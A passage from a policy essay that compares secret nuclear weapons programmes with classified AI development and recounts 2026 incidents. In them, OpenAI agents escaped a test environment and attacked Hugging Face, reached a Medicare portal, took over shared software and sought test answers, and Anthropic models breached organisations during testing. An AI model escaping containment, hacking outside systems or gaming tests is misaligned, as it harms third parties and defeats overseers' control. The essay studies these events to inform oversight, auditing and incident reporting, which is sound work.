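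Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, were more pessimistic. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they compared a US national project with three other futures. They thought a national project might have better security than private companies and reduce competition between them. But if it raced towards superintelligence, it could still lose control of the system, provoke a war with a frightened rival or give a few people too much power. They preferred an international halt to dangerous AI development, with the technical and legal means to enforce it.

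### Classifying a company's research

American officials cannot classify a private company's research at will. Executive Order 13526, which governs most classification, applies only to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. The order also forbids classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

A contract is the easiest way around this limit, because officials can classify the work when a company trains a model for the government. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act may let the executive branch compel companies to accept contracts that promote national defence. The act also lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies. A president might use it to direct so much computing power to one project that nobody else could train a frontier model. She adds that experts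 dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

Congress gave the government much wider powers over nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The act does not cover AI, so Congress would need to pass a new law to treat AI research the same way. It would also have to define which research was dangerous, even though the same methods can improve both a chatbot and a weapon.

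The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid private inventors in any field to disclose the contents of a patent application if publication would harm national security. More than 5,000 secrecy orders are in force. But a company can avoid review by not applying for a patent, and AI companies already keep many of their methods as trade secrets.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to stop people from publishing. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But in 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. A federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First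 Amendment protects computer source code, but the courts have not settled whether it protects model weights.

The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. In 1952 the court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Voluntary contracts avoid most of these problems, because courts generally enforce secrecy agreements that people sign in return for access to classified information.

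### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By December 2026 the US government had chosen a much looser arrangement than Aschenbrenner predicted. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, and to set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works. An external auditor would also test the monitoring, and an independent committee of each company's board would receive the results.

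Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or require a single method of testing. Each company hires its own auditor, which is weaker outside inspection than a regulator with legal powers, because an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. Its job is to coordinate policy, not to build AI.

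The Force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. Counted from the meeting, the period ends on 12 February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, a final report to Trump will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation.

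Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, is designing a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and other problems. The first meeting did not cover new laws, according to Stan. Two days later, after reports that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted visa applications during testing, Clayton said the Force was considering mandatory reporting. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), he said companies were responsible for what their products did, but the government did not want to hold back development. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the Force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

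Officials met the six companies again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for their board committees to meet by then. The companies have promised most of these checks but have yet to show that they work.

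### Secret use and secret training

American agencies already use commercial AI models for classified work. In June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of its Claude models for national security customers and said that agencies were using them in classified settings. The same year, OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for scientists from the nuclear weapons laboratories. In these arrangements, a company develops a model commercially and an agency runs a copy on a secure network. The agency's questions and the model's answers may be secret, but the company did not build the original model under classification rules.

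Training a frontier model as a classified project would be a much larger step, because secrecy rules would then cover the research, the safety tests and any accidents. There is no confirmed public example. The White House's account of the December meeting, as CNA reports it, concerns companies' own models and does not mention classified training.

That silence is weak evidence, since the Pentagon can keep the existence of an unacknowledged programme secret. But a frontier training run would be harder to hide than a small laboratory. Harris and Harris thought a national project might need a data centre using a gigawatt of electricity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Outsiders could probably find such a data centre, but they could not tell from its power supply whether the model inside was secret.

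## How far the weapons record applies to classified AI development

In the secret weapons programmes with the best safety records, engineers understood the hazard, heard about other people's mistakes and could stop work. Where engineers lacked one of these, as at Oak Ridge or in the shipyard that overhauled *Thresher*, secrecy and hierarchical control did not make up for it. Whether this holds for a classified AI project depends on how much AI resembles a warhead or a submarine.

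*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for advice about AI. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military equipment, while AI has uses across the economy, is hard to detect and comes mainly from private companies. Hatz answers that the differences can be useful too, because they can show that a policy that worked for warheads would fail for AI. Six points of comparison matter most for safety.

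### What developers know and can test

Physicists at Los Alamos understood the danger at Oak Ridge before they visited the plant, and could calculate how much uranium was safe to store in one place. Developers of frontier AI cannot calculate a new model's behaviour in this way. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks) got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI worked out the causes afterwards by searching records of millions of runs. It blamed an unexpected combination of impossible test questions, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages between agents. This combination resembles the unplanned interactions that Charles Perrow described.

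The lesson of Oak Ridge applies even more strongly to AI. Compartmentalisation there kept workers from learning something that physicists elsewhere already knew. In an AI project, it could also keep anyone from discovering a hazard if each team sees only one of the clues. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz reviews, concluded from early nuclear history that secrecy can severely damage an organisation's ability to deliberate.

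Warhead designers also had to meet the numerical limits in Carl Walske's 1968 standards, and Sandia could burn and crush components to see how they failed. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that governments have agreed on no comparable limit for AI, so companies apply their own standards. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr suggested that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the ordinary risks of life. He thought experts should estimate a risk and a democratic society should decide whether to accept it.

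In a classified AI project, the same few officials might do both. That need not produce a lax standard, since Walske set strict limits for warheads without any public debate. It would be harder to measure whether a system meets the standard, because an AI model, unlike a warhead, can learn to pass a test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get the answers to a test of their hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's training runs had rewarded models for similar shortcuts.

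The Mark 14 torpedo is a useful precedent. Newport's depth recorder had the same error as the torpedo, so submariners had to find the fault themselves. AI developers can make a similar mistake if they judge a model by the scores it has learned to raise. Tests by people who did not train the model are more likely to catch the mistake, so the comparison also strengthens the case for outside inspection.

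### A product that can leave the building

The Soviet bomb project needed uranium and factories even with stolen plans, but someone who steals an AI model's weights needs only computers to run them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, and there have probably been many more cases that are not public. In this respect the case for secrecy is stronger for AI than for weapons, but it covers only weights and training methods, which a developer could protect while still disclosing its accidents.

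AI agents can also act without instructions, including by looking for ways around their safeguards. A warhead in a burning aircraft may short-circuit, but it is protected by two safety switches, called strong links, because one accident is unlikely to defeat both. An agent can try thousands of combinations until it finds one that defeats two safeguards at once. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside a test environment.

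OpenAI's safeguards also shared a weak point. In both May and July, agents reached the internet through the same piece of shared software. Strategic Air Command had a similar weakness in 1961, when all the telephone lines to it ran through one relay station. OpenAI now recommends several independent safeguards for each security goal.

The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk, where secrecy kept doctors from learning what their patients had inhaled, is probably the closest match for a product that escapes. Those doctors needed a warning, as does a company whose systems an AI agent has entered. The 2026 incidents did far less harm than the anthrax, but they show that a test inside a laboratory can quickly become a problem for people outside it. Secrecy about accidents is therefore more harmful for AI than it was for most warheads.

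### Speed, experts and rivals

SUBSAFE, the Navy's programme for keeping water out of submarines, can keep a record of every part throughout a submarine's decades of service. AI companies revise their systems far more often than the Navy changes its submarines. Even if a model stays the same, changing its instructions, tools or filters can alter what it does. Brundage and colleagues warn that an inspector's finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. The Navy's methods are therefore harder to apply to AI, which weakens the most encouraging lesson in the weapons record.

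The Corona satellite team revised its designs quickly, in secret, and eventually succeeded. But its failures rarely endangered anyone, whereas the failures of an AI agent with internet access can endanger people. A slow chain of command is also more dangerous when the technology changes quickly. Bob Peurifoy pressed for safer warheads for sixteen years, and the old ones were still in service at the end of that time. An AI model with a known fault would probably be obsolete long before sixteen years had passed, but its successors might have inherited the fault.

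In 1942, secrecy did little harm to the calculation of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, because many of the best-qualified physicists already worked on the project. AI experts today are spread across companies, universities and independent research groups in many countries. The United States normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens, so a classified American AI project would exclude many of the people best able to find its mistakes.

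An episode in June 2026 suggests how disruptive restricting AI work by nationality could be. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide two of its models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic decided it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. The government was using export law, not classification, but the nationality rule still cut a developer's own staff off from its product. A state project could train new experts, as Naval Reactors did, but that took Hyman Rickover many years. The comparison with 1942 therefore makes secrecy look riskier for AI.

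Rivalry may continue inside a state AI project, as it did in the nuclear weapons programme. The government opened Livermore in 1952 partly to compete with Los Alamos, and the armed services competed for money and missions. Rivalry can help safety, because competing laboratories have a motive to look for faults in each other's designs. There is also no good evidence that competition between the laboratories caused the fault in Livermore's W47 warhead.

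Hatz describes a mathematical model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. Spending on safety can also increase the overall risk in the model, because it encourages developers to use immature systems sooner. One project with a long lead might therefore be safer than several evenly matched companies. The record of the nuclear laboratories suggests that putting all developers under one government would not remove all the pressure to hurry, but this comparison has the least evidence of the six.

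### Three incidents in 2026

The incidents of 2026 show how developers found out about accidents and whom they told. All of the incidents happened at private companies, so they cannot show how a classified project would behave.

| Incident | Who noticed | When the developer knew | When it told outsiders | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Warning signs from May; recognised its own role on 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July; the public on 21 July | Both companies, outside security advisers, and three independent researchers |
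| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI, when reviewing old records | By 12 August | The government on 10 September | Government agencies, a taskforce and a parliamentary committee |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | Anthropic, when reviewing its tests | By 30 July | The public on 30 July | Anthropic |

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. In May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test did not have to stop. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken control of the shared software, shut it down and rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the attack began four days later.

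According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not realise at the time how significant the messages between agents were. This is what Diane Vaughan called structural secrecy. The people who saw the messages were in a different part of the company from those who could act on them, though nobody was hiding the messages. A classified project could easily have the same problem, and people who tried to get round it could face legal penalties.

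Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without knowing where it came from, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alarm, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had collected, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

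The Australian case took much longer. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got past the controls on a government website for Medicare statistics and reached non-public files, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the access occurred on 18 June and OpenAI first emailed the agency on 10 September. OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover the access, then at least 29 more to tell the government.

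OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before warning people. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he now thinks it is better to warn people with partial information. Secrecy laws did not cause this delay. OpenAI, an unclassified company, chose to wait, as many weapons officials had.

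The government was also slow. OpenAI wrote to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, drawing on documents released to parliament, reports that the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only after nine days. Meanwhile, a senior security official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without the government's agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he said an investigation would also examine why government systems had missed it.

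Anthropic searched its test records after the attack on Hugging Face and found three more cases. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, according to Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*. Counting Hugging Face and the Medicare agency, at most two of the five organisations detected the intrusion themselves. Kwon accepted that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. A developer that kept such discoveries secret could often expect its victims not to find out, whereas a nuclear explosion or a sunken submarine was much harder to hide.

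### What classification would have changed

Secrecy rules would probably have blocked the conversation that solved the Hugging Face case. Employees would have needed permission to reveal that their project had lost control of its agents before they could compare stolen passwords with another company. The executive order's exception for threats to life might not cover a hacked database. Hugging Face could still have published its own notice, but it might not have learned who the attacker was.

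OpenAI reported the flaws in the shared software to its maker on 6 July. Classification could also have prevented this, since intelligence agencies sometimes keep such flaws secret so they can use them. It would have made public corrections harder too. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and three days later corrected what it had said about the role of third parties. The reconstruction and correction gave other companies a more accurate account to learn from.

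OpenAI could have carried out much of its response under classification. A secret project can monitor its agents, search old records and shut down a dangerous model. It might do these things more thoroughly than a company if its commanders are willing to pay. OpenAI's review of possible past incidents was costing more than $500,000 a day, according to the company's account as reported by Information Age.

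Outside investigation of classified AI development would be possible but more difficult. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. If the work had been classified, all three would have needed clearances, and their report would have needed an official review.

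The investigators had limited access even without classification. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the warning signs in May. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the same access as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. METR itself later called for deeper inquiries. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these would examine whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thought a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

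Some warnings might have travelled faster inside a state system. An American project could have used a secure line to Australia's cyber-intelligence agency instead of emailing a public inbox. But its commanders would first have had to decide whether warning an ally about a statistics website was worth revealing the project, so they might have sent the warning within an hour or not at all.

### The case for tighter control

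A classified project might have prevented some of these incidents by running dangerous tests on computers with no internet connection, as military agencies do with their most secret networks. This would probably have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents needed the internet to reach it. It would also have prevented the Medicare agent's breach, but the agent could not have done its research, because its task was to find information online.

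Having fewer developers might also help. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing, so at least three companies had such accidents. If one project replaced these companies, officials would have fewer test environments to secure, and rival firms would not have to share lessons with each other. The benefit would be smaller if the project ran as many experiments as the companies had combined.

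The strongest evidence for hierarchical control is how quickly the American government stopped Anthropic's models in June. The Commerce Department acted within about a day of hearing that researchers had found a way past the models' safety controls. A bill introduced in Congress in July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the government a clearer power. AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box* says the bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a model capable of catastrophic harm. Companies that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a costly model, so it might not cover a secret government model that earned nothing.

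A power to halt is useful only if the people who hold it know what to stop. The June order came six days before OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, and it concerned a different company's models. Nobody in government appears to have known about the agents at OpenAI. On 27 June, the staff who knew something was wrong had the authority to stop the test and considered doing so, but decided against it because they didn't understand the problem well enough.

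A power to halt AI models can also be used imprecisely. Anthropic said the June order gave no specific details of the security concern, and public access to one of the models was not restored for 18 days. The Pentagon had been in dispute with the company since March over limits on the use of its models. Rasser therefore wants Congress to create a review agency with set procedures and protection from political pressure.

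Tighter access to AI can also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack, the safety controls on commercial AI services blocked them, so they used a Chinese model they could run themselves. Ondrejka, who reports this, works for a company that sells AI software to the military and so has an interest in wider access, but Hugging Face described the problem in the same way. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued in a statement published by OpenAI (2026) that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety. He also has an interest, because his company's business depends on open models.

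On balance, isolated computers are the best reason to expect fewer accidents of this kind in a state project. A private company could isolate its tests too, and after July OpenAI blocked most of its research systems' routes to the internet. The benefit therefore comes from security engineering and does not require the government to classify the accidents.

### Auditing at four levels

If a classified project begins anyway, the choice of safeguards matters more than the argument over whether it should exist. Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed proposal for inspecting AI developers in January 2026. They want independent auditors to examine private information about a company's models, computers and management, then report how far its safety claims are true. They define four levels of confidence:

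| Level | Access | What auditors could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One system, usually for a few weeks | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Hidden systems and any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Several systems, internal documents and staff interviews, for months | Careless practice and selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample and skilful fraud |
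| 3 | All models and any area of concern, for years | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous checks by several teams, with surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Only the first audit level was in use when the proposal appeared. The proposal suggested that the second could be ready by mid-2026, and the third and fourth perhaps during 2027 if developers and governments invested heavily. It roughly estimated that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a third- or fourth-level audit several million dollars a year, which is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

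The paper also warns auditors against inspecting only the most visible product, because a company may have a well-behaved public model and a much riskier one in its laboratory. In OpenAI's case, an internal research model that the company never meant to release did most of the damage. A classified project would have no public model, so its auditors would have to begin with the internal ones.

The scheme does not require auditors to publish secrets, and its highest level is expected to involve governments and possibly security clearances. But the levels describe how closely auditors look and do not give them the power to stop anything.

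### Safeguards that could survive classification

The power to withhold approval is the most important addition. SUBSAFE shows that cleared people inside a secret programme can hold this power, because its safety office can refuse to certify a submarine that the programme manager wants to deliver. An AI project could require a similar signature before starting a large training run or giving agents access to the internet. SUBSAFE's known weakness is that it relies on honest records, and a foundry's director of metallurgy falsified records for decades. For AI, a second level of auditing would help, with inspectors repeating a sample of the developer's tests themselves. Because AI systems change so often, a signature would also have to lapse when the system changed.

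Incident reports could circulate among compartments without reaching the public. Naval Reactors already does this. Had OpenAI's incident team received and understood the observations from May, it might have taken the alarm of 27 June more seriously. The naval system's weakness is that people can leave things out, as sailors on the submarine *Hampton* did when they falsified the log of chemical checks. Automatic records of what AI agents do are harder to falsify if the agents can't alter them. Someone would also need access to every compartment's records, which would make that person a valuable target for spies.

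Engineers need a protected way to disagree. The clearest precedent is Glenn Fowler's 1974 letter about unsafe warheads, but it went to officials who would have had to pay for the repairs. A better channel would lead to someone who had no budget or deadline to protect and had to answer by a fixed date. Hastings-Woodhouse's seven proposed features for a national project include protection for dissenters. Brundage and colleagues go further at their highest level and suggest paying whistleblowers who reveal stolen material or hidden computing power. In a classified project, whistleblowers could go to prison unless a cleared office outside the chain of command received their reports and paid the rewards.

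A project could publish its safety findings without describing what its systems can do. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which inspects American warhead plants, has done something similar for years in its weekly reports. But the Department of Energy controls the Board's access, and began refusing some of its requests in 2026. An AI inspector would need a legal right of access that the project's managers could not suspend. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving a full report to the developer's board, and in some cases to regulators, while the public receives a shorter or redacted version.

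Information about safety will sometimes be hard to separate from information about capability. A report that an agent escaped from a test also reveals that it was able to. Hatz describes Ding's study of American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that complex safety systems were harder to share than simple ones, because explaining them required trust and could expose secrets. An AI project could probably publish the date of an accident, the kind of harm and the remedy, but not always the cause.

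Governments may also prefer to publish nothing. An executive order of June 2026 required American agencies to create a classified process for testing frontier models. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that the administration declined in August to publish its wider framework for AI. If both the tests and the results are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed a demanding test or an easy one.

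OpenAI was allowed to remove material from the investigators' report on the Hugging Face attack. At the top of the report, Wijk and colleagues stated that, except where they said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A cleared inspector could attach a similar statement to a public summary, so that readers would at least know whether the inspector thought the missing passages mattered.
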